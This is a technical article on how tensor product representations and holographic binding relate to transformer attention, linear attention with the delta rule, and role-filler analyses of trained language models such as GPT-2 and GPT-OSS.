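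Some of the same researchers went on to replace attention. In malware detection, a program can be a sequence of 100,000 steps or more, and standard attention compares every step with every other. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, instead bind each key to its value and add up all the pairs:

**β** = Σ_i **k**_i ⊛ **v**_i

The Hrrformer unbinds **β** with the query at position t and measures the cosine between the result and the actual value **v**_t. It turns the cosines for all positions into weights that sum to 1, then multiplies each value by its weight. For T positions and vectors of H entries, its running time grows as T × H log H instead of T² × H.

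If the keys and values were random hypervectors, **β** would hold far too many pairs for reliable retrieval. With 100,000 random pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the retrieved vector would have a cosine of about 0.003 with the right value, a tenth of the typical accidental overlap. The Hrrformer can work only because its keys and values are not random, and because it needs a rough weight for each position rather than an exact copy of an item. Alam and colleagues report accuracy close to the best on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences, with training up to 280 times as fast, but they do not claim that the model handles structure better.

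### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent designs use the same mathematics for narrower purposes. Tensor Product Attention (2025), described in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), writes each token's keys and values, across all heads, as sums of a few outer products. A language model has to store the keys and values of every earlier token while it generates text. With 32 heads of 128 entries, this takes 8,192 numbers per token. Using two outer products each for the keys and the values reduces this to 640, because the model stores only the vectors that form the products. The sums have the same form as Smolensky's representation, but they are used for compression, and no vector has to represent a grammatical role. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) reuses the score from holographic embeddings to learn a grammar from unlabelled sentences,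 applying it to grammar symbols instead of people and places.

Varun Dhanraj and Chris Eliasmith (2025) attached a VSA module to the language model Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. One trained network translates the model's internal vector into a hypervector that encodes the numbers and the type of problem. Hand-written rules compute the answer, and another trained network translates the answer back and mixes it into the model's own vector. On arithmetic that requires exact rule-following, the modified model solved many times more problems than step-by-step prompting or fine-tuning did. But people have to write the rules for each type of problem, so the module works much like a calculator inside the model. The experiment shows that a language model can exchange structured information with a VSA, but not whether a VSA would improve the model's general reasoning.

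### Why large models do without it

Heavy computation, the most obvious explanation, applies to only some of the designs. It rules out full tensor products for vectors of the usual size, and it kept the first tree machine from handling deep trees. Having fewer weights does not by itself make a model faster, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. This is because transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications that engineers have optimized heavily. The TP-Transformer, however, adds only one entry-by-entry product per head and 11 percent more weights, so the extra computation would hardly have been an obstacle if the design had brought a large and reliable improvement.

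Choosing the roles is a more serious difficulty. Roles that could take any value helped with mathematics but hurt summarization, and the tree machine needed a parser to handle longer sequences. A general-purpose model has to handle code, conversation and arithmetic, and no one knows a set of roles that suits all three. The network can learn the roles from data instead, but it can also fail to learn them, as Park and colleagues found.

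On the Mathematics Dataset, adding weights and training for longer also improved the standard transformer, and by more than binding did. Most of the dramatic results come from small models without pretraining, which have no other way to learn how an unfamiliar word behaves. Soulos and colleagues excluded large pretrained models to test the architecture rather than the effect of its training data. They add that even models trained on vast amounts of text struggle with examples unlike those they have seen. Schlag and colleagues expected further gains once computers could handle the full tensor product, and the 2023 paper on tree machines expressed hope of scaling up to language modelling.

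These replies are reasonable, but the experiments cannot confirm them. The largest TP-Transformer in the mathematics tests had 49 million weights, while current language models have tens to hundreds of billions. A fair test would train two large models on the same text with the same computing budget, one with built-in binding and one without. A 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues, including the designers Smolensky and Soulos, gives a reason to expect a modest difference. It found that sums of bound roles and fillers closely approximate the vectors of seven language models with no built-in binding.

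## Whether transformer attention performs binding

Attention in a standard transformer pairs a key vector with a value vector for each token, and a query that resembles the key retrieves the value. If we treat the key as a role and the value as a filler, this looks like unbinding. The match is exact for *linear attention*, a variant that needs less compute and that several large models now use in most of their layers. For ordinary attention, the comparison is partly mathematical and partly an analogy.

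### Linear attention is a tensor product memory

Ordinary attention passes the dot products of the query **q** with the keys **k**_i through a *softmax*, which exponentiates them and divides by their total so that the weights add up to 1. Without the softmax, the weights are the dot products themselves, and the output is

Σ_i **v**_i (**k**_i · **q**) = (Σ_i **v**_i **k**_iᵀ) **q** = S**q**

Both sides give the same result but compute it in a different order. The left side compares the query with every stored key. The right side adds the outer product of each value and key to a matrix S as the tokens arrive, then multiplies S by the query. S is Smolensky's tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles. S stays the same size however long the text is, so reading from it takes no more computation after a million tokens than after ten.

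Reading S with one of the stored keys, **k**_j, scaled to length 1, gives

S**k**_j = **v**_j + Σ_(i≠j) **v**_i (**k**_i · **k**_j)

The second term is crosstalk, and it vanishes only if **k**_j is orthogonal to the other keys or the contributions from the other items cancel. Suppose S stores (1, 2) under the key (1, 0) and (3, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The keys have a dot product of 0.6, so reading with (1, 0) returns (1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 1) = (2.8, 2.6).

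Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out this link to Smolensky. They also showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a 1991 design in which one network sets another's connection strengths by adding outer products. Practical versions of linear attention first apply a function φ to the keys and queries to keep the attention weights positive, so the number of entries in φ(**k**) becomes the role dimension. Smolensky assumed a designer who knows the structure and picks the roles, whereas a transformer has to learn its keys.

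Schlag and colleagues tested the limits of such a memory by training models with 64-entry keys to recall between 20 and 600 random pairs. Plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions whose φ expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 entries began to fail as the number of pairs approached the size of the expanded keys. Softmax attention did best, although training it to convergence was difficult with more than 500 keys.

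These are limits on nearly exact recall. With random 128-entry keys, each additional pair adds noise whose squared length is 1/128 that of a value. After 129 pairs, the noise is about as long as the value, but the result still has a cosine of about 0.7 with the right answer. After a million pairs, the noise would be 88 times as long as the value. A model that processes long texts therefore has to remove pairs from S as well as add them.

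### Overwriting instead of accumulating

If a story puts Mary in the kitchen and later in the garden, a plain sum returns **kitchen** + **garden** when queried with her key. Schlag and colleagues replaced the sum with the *delta rule*, an error-correcting rule from 1960:

S ← S + β(**v** − S**k**)**k**ᵀ

As in Schlag and Schmidhuber's memory for stories, the rule writes only the difference between the new value and S**k**, the value that the memory currently returns for the key. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write, and the network computes it afresh for each token. For a key of length 1, reading the updated memory gives

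S_new **k** = S**k** + β(**v** − S**k**)(**k** · **k**) = (1 − β)S**k** + β**v**

With β = 1 the garden completely replaces the kitchen, and with β = 0 nothing changes. A key orthogonal to **k** returns exactly what it did before, because **k**ᵀ multiplied by that key is 0.

The rule guarantees correct retrieval only for the item it has just written. In the numerical example, writing (3, 1) with β = 1 makes its key return exactly (3, 1), but the older key (1, 0) then returns (2.44, 1.88) instead of (1, 2). Writing both pairs many times would remove this error, but each token in a running text arrives only once.

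Schlag and colleagues tested overwriting with sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values, so many keys received a new value partway through. The model had to return the latest one. The delta rule learned this better than the alternatives, and the plain sum failed. On Wikipedia text, models with about 90 million weights had a perplexity of 33.0 with the sum, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 with softmax attention. When the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next, the sum's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta rule's was 29.4.

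Correcting one association at a time is a slow way to clear a memory when the topic changes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore multiply the entire matrix by a number α between 0 and 1 before each delta update:

S ← αS + β(**v** − αS**k**)**k**ᵀ

This is the same decay used in a VSA memory that forgets, except that the network sets α for each token. An α near 0 erases the memory, and an α near 1 leaves the plain delta rule. Yang and colleagues compared three models with 1.3 billion weights on finding one item hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. Mamba2 is an alternative design that uses decay without the delta correction.

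| Model | Passkey in repetitive filler | Number in ordinary text | Long random identifier in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule only) | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba2 (decay only) | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

The delta rule writes little when the filler is repetitive, because the memory already returns the right values, so the passkey stays in memory. Ordinary text fills the matrix with competing associations. Even the combined rule retrieved the number only 29.6 percent of the time when the text was twice as long.

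### Large models that use the delta rule

Since 2025, large language models have used these memories in most of their attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, and Alibaba kept this design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each entry of the key its own decay rate instead of using one rate for the whole matrix. Their company, Moonshot, then scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion weights in Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts the layers of K3 and its successor.

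| Model | Year | Layers with a delta-rule memory | Remaining attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | 36 of 48 | 12 with softmax attention |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 3 in every 4 | Softmax attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 | 24 with softmax attention over the whole text |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 | 24 with softmax attention over up to 2,048 selected positions |

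Other developers have adopted Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (technical report, November 2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion weights raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

All of these models keep some softmax layers because the matrix memory has poor recall. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* calls linear attention "fast but weak at recall", and Zhang and colleagues call long-context retrieval the main bottleneck of purely linear models. The softmax layers give the model regular access to individual earlier tokens.

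Models that mix softmax attention layers with linear-attention layers can recall as well as models with softmax attention alone, or better. *Kimi Linear* compares three models with 48 billion weights and the same training data on texts of about 128,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests, the model with only softmax layers scored 81.3, the mixture with Gated DeltaNet 80.5 and the mixture with Kimi Delta Attention 84.3. On MRCR, which asks for one of several similar passages in a long conversation, the scores were 22.6, 23.9 and 29.6, in the same order. Alibaba Cloud found that Qwen3-Next beat an earlier model with more softmax layers on RULER at every length tested.

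These scores come from mixtures, so they don't show how much of the recall comes from the matrices. In smaller experiments that isolate the matrices, Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer models without softmax attention to reverse a random sequence, to recall the values paired with several keys, and to keep track of 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate on all three tasks as the sequences grew to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, which decays its memory but never corrects it, failed all three.

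About three quarters of the attention layers in these models therefore store context as a sum of outer products, subject to the crosstalk that Smolensky analysed in 1990. The keys need not stand for roles like "subject" and "object", because the equations are the same when a key encodes a word's identity, its topic or its place in the text.

### What softmax attention stores

Softmax attention stores each token by appending its key and value to a list, rather than adding them to what is already stored. Their shared position in the list pairs them, like a name and phone number in the same row of a table. Storing a new pair leaves the old ones unchanged, but the memory grows with every token. For a head with 128-entry keys and values, after only 64 tokens the list takes up as much space as a matrix memory.

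Softmax attention mixes values only when the model reads them. If one key among 1,000 matches the query and scores 12 higher than each of the others, its value gets 1/(1 + 999e⁻¹²), or 99.4 percent, of the weight, and the output is almost exactly that value. If the key scores only 5 higher, the share falls to 13 percent and the output is mostly a blend of the other 999 values. The exponential turns moderate differences in score into near-perfect selection. Linear attention cannot do this because its weights grow only in proportion to the dot products.

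Formally, softmax attention can also be written as a tensor product memory. The exponential has the series

e^(**q** · **k**) = 1 + **q** · **k** + (**q** · **k**)²/2 + …

and each power is itself a dot product of tensor products, since (**q** · **k**)² = (**q** ⊗ **q**) · (**k** ⊗ **k**). Softmax weights, before the division by their total, are therefore dot products between infinitely long vectors built from **q** and **k**. A matrix that stored values under such keys would give the same result as the list. No computer can build that matrix, and Schlag and colleagues found that an approximation based on random features never reached zero error in their recall test, even with 512 features.

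Attention returns a weighted sum of values, Σ α_i **v**_i, where α_i is the weight on position i, so the output does not contain the keys. If a head attends equally to *cats* and *dogs*, it outputs the average of their values, which is the same whichever word was the subject, unless the values differ by role. Attention alone therefore reads from key-value pairs, and the model needs a further operation to put a bound pair into the residual stream.

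One candidate is the matrix that each head applies to its output. If one head attends to the subject and another to the object, the verb's position receives

W₁ **v**_cats + W₂ **v**_dogs

This has the form of matrix binding, with a separate matrix for each role, and it distinguishes *cats chase dogs* from *dogs chase cats*. But the matrices used in VSAs are orthogonal and lose no information, whereas a head in GPT-2 small reduces a 768-entry vector to a 64-entry value, so it keeps at most 64 dimensions of the filler. Whether any heads specialize by role in this way depends on training.

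### Soft unbinding as mathematics and as analogy

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that transformers are approximate vector symbolic architectures. On this account, queries and keys define roles, values are fillers, attention weights perform "soft unbinding", and the residual stream is a bundle of bound pairs. Dhayalkar expects the approximation to be good when keys are nearly orthogonal, attention concentrates on a few positions, and the vectors are properly normalised.

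The claim that attention performs binding is partly true by definition. Unbinding a tensor product gives a sum of fillers, weighted by how well their roles match the unbinding vector. Attention similarly gives a sum of values, weighted by a softmax over how well their keys match a query. The residual stream is a running sum, and a sum of nearly orthogonal vectors is a bundle. These statements hold for every transformer, including an untrained one with random weights, so they cannot explain why a trained model reasons well or badly.

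The equations don't imply that the keys encode roles in a reusable way or that the residual stream contains roles bound to fillers. Both are empirical claims. Dhayalkar writes that each attention output corresponds to one or more bound pairs, but the output contains no key, so the head matrices or some other mechanism would have to do the binding.

Many transformers do bind keys to their positions, using a standard VSA operation. Their *rotary position embedding* takes the entries of each query and key two at a time and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This is closer to phase addition, the binding operation in Fourier holographic reduced representations, than to the VSA permutation Dhayalkar compares it to. However, the rotation applies only to queries and keys, so it helps decide which tokens to read but does not change the values that attention returns.

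Dhayalkar notes that in real models keys overlap, heads serve several purposes at once, and attention is often spread over many tokens. He attributes reasoning errors such as confused variables to these departures from the ideal. This makes the proposal hard to refute, because good reasoning then counts as clean binding and bad reasoning as failed binding. A model that attended to the wrong word would also confuse variables, even without crosstalk.

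The paper reports no experiments but suggests three measurements: how well a filler can be recovered with its role, how errors grow as more pairs share a vector, and how closely a head's action matches a known VSA operation. Each can be turned into a test that the proposal could fail:

- **Recovery.** Fit a rule that reads the subject from a vector using some nouns, then try it on nouns left out of the fitting. If it fails on the new nouns, the model has no common rule for binding subjects, at least of the kind fitted.
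- **Interference.** Put more pairs into one vector. Crosstalk predicts that errors rise with the number of pairs and the similarity of their roles. If errors depend only on how far apart the words are in the text, crosstalk is not the cause.
- **Editing.** Exchange the subject and object inside the vector. If the model's answers don't change accordingly, it doesn't use that representation, however readable it is.

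Researchers should run the same measurements on an untrained transformer. If it scores as well as a trained one, the scores reflect the architecture rather than anything the model learned.

### Searching GPT-2's weights for bundles

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for VSA operations in the weights of GPT-2 small. Each of its 12 layers has a feed-forward network with 3,072 units, or *neurons*. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and, if the result is high enough, adds its output vector to the stream. If the stream is a bundle, a neuron that detects any of several words should have input weights resembling the sum of those words' vectors.

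The first test checked whether GPT-2's vectors are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot products between different vectors are small compared with those of each vector with itself. The word vectors, the attention matrices and the output vectors of the neurons all met this criterion. This is consistent with a VSA, but random vectors with this many dimensions are nearly orthogonal before any training, so the result is weak evidence about what GPT-2 learned.

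Next they tried to rebuild each neuron's input weights from word vectors. For each neuron, they collected words whose vectors were similar to its weights and added these vectors one at a time, most similar first, keeping a word only if it raised the cosine between the sum and the weights. They dropped words with a cosine below 0.05, and most of those below 0.1. They left the sum unweighted because a weighted sum of enough vectors can match anything.

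In the first layer, the cosine was at least 0.5 for more than 80 percent of neurons and at least 0.3 for more than 95 percent, counting matches to attention outputs as well as words. One neuron matched a sum of first names such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Rebecca" with a cosine of 0.69. Another matched a sum of "remarked", "commented", "complained", "said" and similar words with a cosine of 0.63. For later layers, Knittel and colleagues added the output vectors of earlier neurons and attention heads to the pool. The cosine was at least 0.3 for 30 to 50 percent of neurons in the middle layers and for most neurons in the first and last layers. Most sums contained up to 40 vectors.

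Without a baseline, a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence, because the search had many vectors to choose from. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. If their vectors were independent and random, the sum of the 40 that best match an arbitrary 768-entry vector would have a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Real word vectors are correlated, and the search considered only each word's closest neurons, so 0.6 is not the right baseline for GPT-2. The study still needed a baseline, such as the same search on shuffled weights.

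Two other findings are harder to explain by chance. One second-layer neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with a combination of two first-layer neurons, both with negative signs. The best two vectors from a random pool of this size would reach about 0.2. The word lists also agree with independent descriptions. Neuronpedia, a public database of neuron explanations, describes the first-name neuron as responding to "first names of people".

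The paper's only causal test used one neuron and two prompts. The neuron, in the eighth layer, seems to promote the word "to" after certain words. As expected, setting its output to zero made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

The experiments support bundling more than binding. A neuron that responds to any of several first names has learned a sum, which doesn't require roles. The case for binding rests on describing each weight matrix as a binding operator because its vectors are nearly orthogonal, but almost any large random matrix meets that standard. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that they studied only one small model.

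### A symbolic program compiled into a transformer

We can also ask what attention can do, regardless of what it learns in training. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues wrote symbolic programs and built a compiler to translate them into transformer weights. The resulting network runs the program exactly, and the purpose of every weight is known because none comes from training.

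In the main example, the prompt shows one sequence of symbols and a rearranged version of it, then a new sequence to rearrange in the same way. The programs consist of rules of the form "if a position meets this condition, copy this information from it". The vector at each position is a tensor product representation that holds several variables and their values.

In a simplified case, suppose the variables are *phrase*, *place* and *word*, and the answer should begin with the first word of the second phrase. The query contains **2** ⊗ **phrase** + **1** ⊗ **place**. If the vectors for variables are orthonormal, and so are the vectors for values, the dot product of the query with the vector at each position equals the number of variables whose values match. This score is 2 at the first word of the second phrase and at most 1 everywhere else. Attention selects the position with the score of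 2 and copies its value for *word* into the vector where the answer is being built.

Attention and binding are separate operations here. The residual stream holds the bound pairs, and attention compares them and moves their contents between positions. Unlike a standard transformer, the compiled network uses all-or-nothing attention, which picks only the best match, and has no feed-forward networks. The first difference is minor, because multiplying the scores by 15 before a softmax gives each wrong position less than a millionth of the weight of the right one, and 100,000 wrong positions together get about 3 percent.

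Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their programming language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation given unlimited memory and time. This refutes the claim that a transformer's basic operations cannot manipulate symbols, but it does not show that a language model trained on text manipulates them in this way. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to predict the next token, and many different sets of weights can make the same predictions. A trained model could complete the rearrangement task perfectly using many special-case rules, or using tensor products in a rotated form that no one would recognise from the weights alone.

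## Approximating trained networks with role-filler sums

It should be possible to fit a tensor product to a trained network's vectors even if nobody could recognise one in its weights. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). They search for the linearly transformed tensor product that best matches the network's vectors, replace the real vectors with the fitted ones, and check whether the network still answers correctly.

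### Fitting a sum and substituting it

Take a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads the list and produces one vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set of new lists. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and where. DISCOVER tests whether it does so with roles and fillers:

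1. Record the encoder's vector for each of many lists.
2. Choose a *role scheme*, a rule that gives every letter in a list a role.
3. Use gradient descent to find the filler vectors, role vectors, matrix W and constant **b** that bring W(Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b** as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
4. For new lists, compute this sum and give it to the decoder in place of the encoder's vector. The *substitution accuracy* is the share of lists for which the decoder's whole output is correct.

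The decoder keeps its original weights, even though its input vectors now come from an equation instead of an encoder. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C. The last column gives the number of roles each scheme needs for lists of up to six letters.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
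| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last | third-to-last | second-to-last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | first and fourth-to-last | second and third-to-last | third and second-to-last | fourth and last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, substitution accuracy was at least 99.98 percent for every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense because the decoder has to begin with the last letter. The bag of words, which doesn't encode order, failed.

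Nothing guarantees such a good fit. If E stands for the vector of a list, left-to-right roles require that

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

because the terms for Q and S cancel and V takes Q's place. A nonlinear network has no built-in reason to obey this equation. However, a richer role scheme can imitate a poorer one. If all the bidirectional roles for a first letter have the same vector, and likewise for the other positions, the scheme reduces to left-to-right. A good fit therefore shows that a set of roles is sufficient to describe the vectors, not that the network makes every distinction in the set.

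### Early results with recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method with recurrent networks that processed lists of digits. The substitution accuracies for networks that read and write in one direction depended on the task:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
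| Copy the list | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort it | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and these networks had discarded most of it. Which roles fit also depended on the network's design. For a network that processed each list as a tree, only roles based on tree positions gave a good fit. No scheme fitted a network that read and wrote in both directions, which copied only 83 percent of lists correctly. It may have used other roles, a format that is not a tensor product, or no consistent format.

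The results for real sentences were much weaker. McCoy and colleagues approximated four sentence encoders that predate today's language models, and found that a bag of words did almost as well as any structured scheme. The main exceptions came from a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a classifier gave the same answer on the approximation as on the real vector in 76 percent of cases with tree roles and 58 percent with a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the encoders' training tasks had not required much attention to structure.

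Users of the method also have to guess the right roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues replaced the guess with a second network that reads the input and assigns each word a mixture of up to 50 learned roles. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump opposite left", which means turning left twice and then jumping. The learned roles reached a substitution accuracy of 94.8 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for the best hand-made scheme.

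Soulos and colleagues also worked out what most of the learned roles meant. One role occurred only with the word "and". Another always marked the last word before "after", which is where "twice" or "thrice" would appear. They wrote rules for assigning the roles, which matched the learned assignments exactly for 98.7 percent of commands. But when they tried learned roles on the four sentence encoders, they still found no clear evidence of structure.

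### Letter lists in four architectures

The 2026 study extends the method to transformers. It begins with lists of up to six letters and three tasks: copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four types on each task:

- a feed-forward network that receives the whole list at once
- a recurrent network
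- a standard transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each letter
- a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder sees only the vector at the first position

The bottleneck forces a transformer to pack the whole list into one vector. In the standard version, each fitted vector contains only one letter and its role, so fitting these vectors is a much weaker test of whether the network adds letter-role pairs together.

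Bidirectional roles worked for all twelve combinations of network and task. The lowest mean substitution accuracy was 0.973, for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists, and the other eleven means were above 0.99. Neighbour roles always did worse, although they have 729 role vectors to adjust instead of 21. Neighbour roles give a few pairs of lists the same representation, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A, but the comparison is still good evidence that extra parameters do not explain the success of bidirectional roles.

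Networks that learned to sort lists gave a different result, as they had in 2018. A bag of words fitted them reasonably well, and even the best scheme reached only 87.1 percent for the standard transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may combine several kinds of role or use only a rough version of a tensor product.

### What the vector at a period contains

A language model has one vector per token in every layer, so no single vector obviously represents a sentence. Earlier work had found that punctuation marks carry information about the text before them, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the final period. They took it from five depths in each of seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a small transformer as a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from that vector, then gave the decoder the fitted role-filler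 sums instead.

| Text before the period | Decoder's accuracy with the model's vector | Best role scheme | Accuracy with the fitted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences, such as *The spy helped the poet* | 100% | Subject, verb, object | 100% |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Typically above 85% | Bidirectional | About the same |
| Sentences with varied grammar | Typically above 50% | Bidirectional | Higher, often by a wide margin |

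A sentence counted as correct only if the decoder reproduced every word, so even 50 percent accuracy means that the vector holds a lot of information. For the varied sentences, roles based on a word's position in the string did much better than roles based on its grammatical position. This was also true when McCoy and colleagues trained the decoder to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The period's vector seems to record word order more than who did what to whom.

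A fitted vector can produce the correct output without being close to the original. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) therefore also reports R², the share of the vectors' variation that the fit explains. In small recurrent networks, mean substitution accuracy was 99.97 percent and mean R² was 0.94. For simple sentences, R² was above 0.90 in models designed to produce sentence vectors and above 0.60 for the period vectors of three language models.

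Those sentences differed only in their subject, verb and object. If the separate contributions of these three words leave up to 40 percent of the variation unexplained, much of the rest probably depends on combinations of words, such as how likely a chef is to help a linguist. A role-filler sum has no term for these combinations.

The role-filler sum predicts how a vector changes when one word changes. In ModernBERT, an encoder model, Zhang and McCoy compared sentences that differed only in their subject. Changing one subject to another shifted the vector in nearly the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence, with a mean cosine of 0.89 between shifts. The shift computed from the fitted vectors had a cosine of 0.94 with the actual shifts.

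The period experiments show that a new decoder can read a role-filler sum out of a language model's vectors, but not that the language model itself does so.

### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

To find out, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and let the model itself produce the answer. They used six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
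- syllogisms with a choice of four conclusions
- predicting the output of short Python programs that change lists
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- turning past-tense sentences into the present tense
- turning statements into yes/no questions

For each task, they fitted one equation per layer. They then replaced the vectors at every position where the prompts differed, in all 25 layers, and kept the model's own vectors only for the fixed instructions. The work took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time.

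The role schemes differed in two ways. A vector could contain only its own token or all the tokens so far, and the roles could be general positions or positions specific to the task, such as "second letter in list x". The best scheme for every task included all the tokens so far and used task-specific roles. Each role combined the position of the earlier token with the position of the vector that stores it. In *The spy helped the poet*, the vector at *helped* would contain

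**the** ⊗ **r**(subject article, verb) + **spy** ⊗ **r**(subject, verb) + **helped** ⊗ **r**(verb, verb)

With this scheme, mean accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks. GPT-OSS solved 76 percent of the syllogisms and at least 94 percent of the problems in each of the other tasks. The best scheme had more roles than its general counterpart in five tasks, which might have given it an advantage, but it also fitted better in the syllogisms, where it had fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

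Arithmetic had the largest gap. One possible reason is that a vector in GPT-OSS already contains an intermediate result, such as the result of −6 × 3, which depends on two numbers jointly and so cannot be represented by a sum of separate role-filler pairs. The model can still compute the product while generating the answer, because its ordinary layers process each new token.

### Constituent surgery

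If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, we can replace one pair by subtracting it and adding another. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique, which they called *constituent surgery*. When they subtracted the vector for "opposite" from their network's encoding of "jump opposite left" and added the one for "around", the decoder carried out "jump around left".

In GPT-OSS, information about a word spreads to every later position, so an edit has to change all of them. To turn the *spy* in *The spy helped the poet* into an *astronaut*, McCoy and colleagues make these changes in each layer:

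| Vector at | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| *The* | Nothing | Nothing |
| *spy* | W(**spy** ⊗ **r**(subject, subject)) | W(**astronaut** ⊗ **r**(subject, subject)) |
| *helped* | W(**spy** ⊗ **r**(subject, verb)) | W(**astronaut** ⊗ **r**(subject, verb)) |
| *the* | W(**spy** ⊗ **r**(subject, object article)) | W(**astronaut** ⊗ **r**(subject, object article)) |
| *poet* | W(**spy** ⊗ **r**(subject, object)) | W(**astronaut** ⊗ **r**(subject, object)) |
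| the period | W(**spy** ⊗ **r**(subject, period)) | W(**astronaut** ⊗ **r**(subject, period)) |

Everything else in the vectors stays as GPT-OSS computed it. If the edit works, the model's passive sentence will be *The poet was helped by the astronaut*.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the mean accuracy was 90.3 percent. Edits such as changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8 percent of the time. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0 percent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8 percent of the time, even though a verb in the output also had to change from singular to plural.

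Changes of role are a stronger test of the role-filler hypothesis than changes of filler. Replacing a word's identity at its own position is much like giving the model another word, whereas moving an adjective requires changing information about the sentence stored at other positions. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector of the word concerned and left later positions alone, changes of filler worked almost as well as before, but changes of role became much less accurate. The edits also cannot work by changing built-in position vectors, because GPT-OSS uses rotary position embedding instead.

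An edit could still succeed by moving a word along the string without regard to grammar. To test this, McCoy and colleagues paired sentences such as these:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.*
- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.*

In both sentences, moving *popular* to *librarian* shifts it from the fifth position to the eighth. In the first sentence it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. Edits applied to the matching kind of sentence succeeded at least 94 percent of the time. With prepositional phrases like these, mismatched edits succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. With relative clauses, mismatched edits succeeded 0 to 61 percent of the time, so the model's roles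 for those sentences seem to mix grammar with word order.

### Pairs that the fit has never seen

None of these results proves that the network combines roles with fillers by a common rule. Even if the network stored every pair as an unrelated item, an equation fitted to each pair separately could approximate the network and even be used to edit it.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs from the fitting. For the letter networks, for example, they fitted the equation without any lists that had C in third place, though the networks had seen such lists in training. If a network represents C in third place by the same rule as other pairs, the equation should correctly predict its vectors for those lists from the values fitted for C in other places and for other letters in third place.

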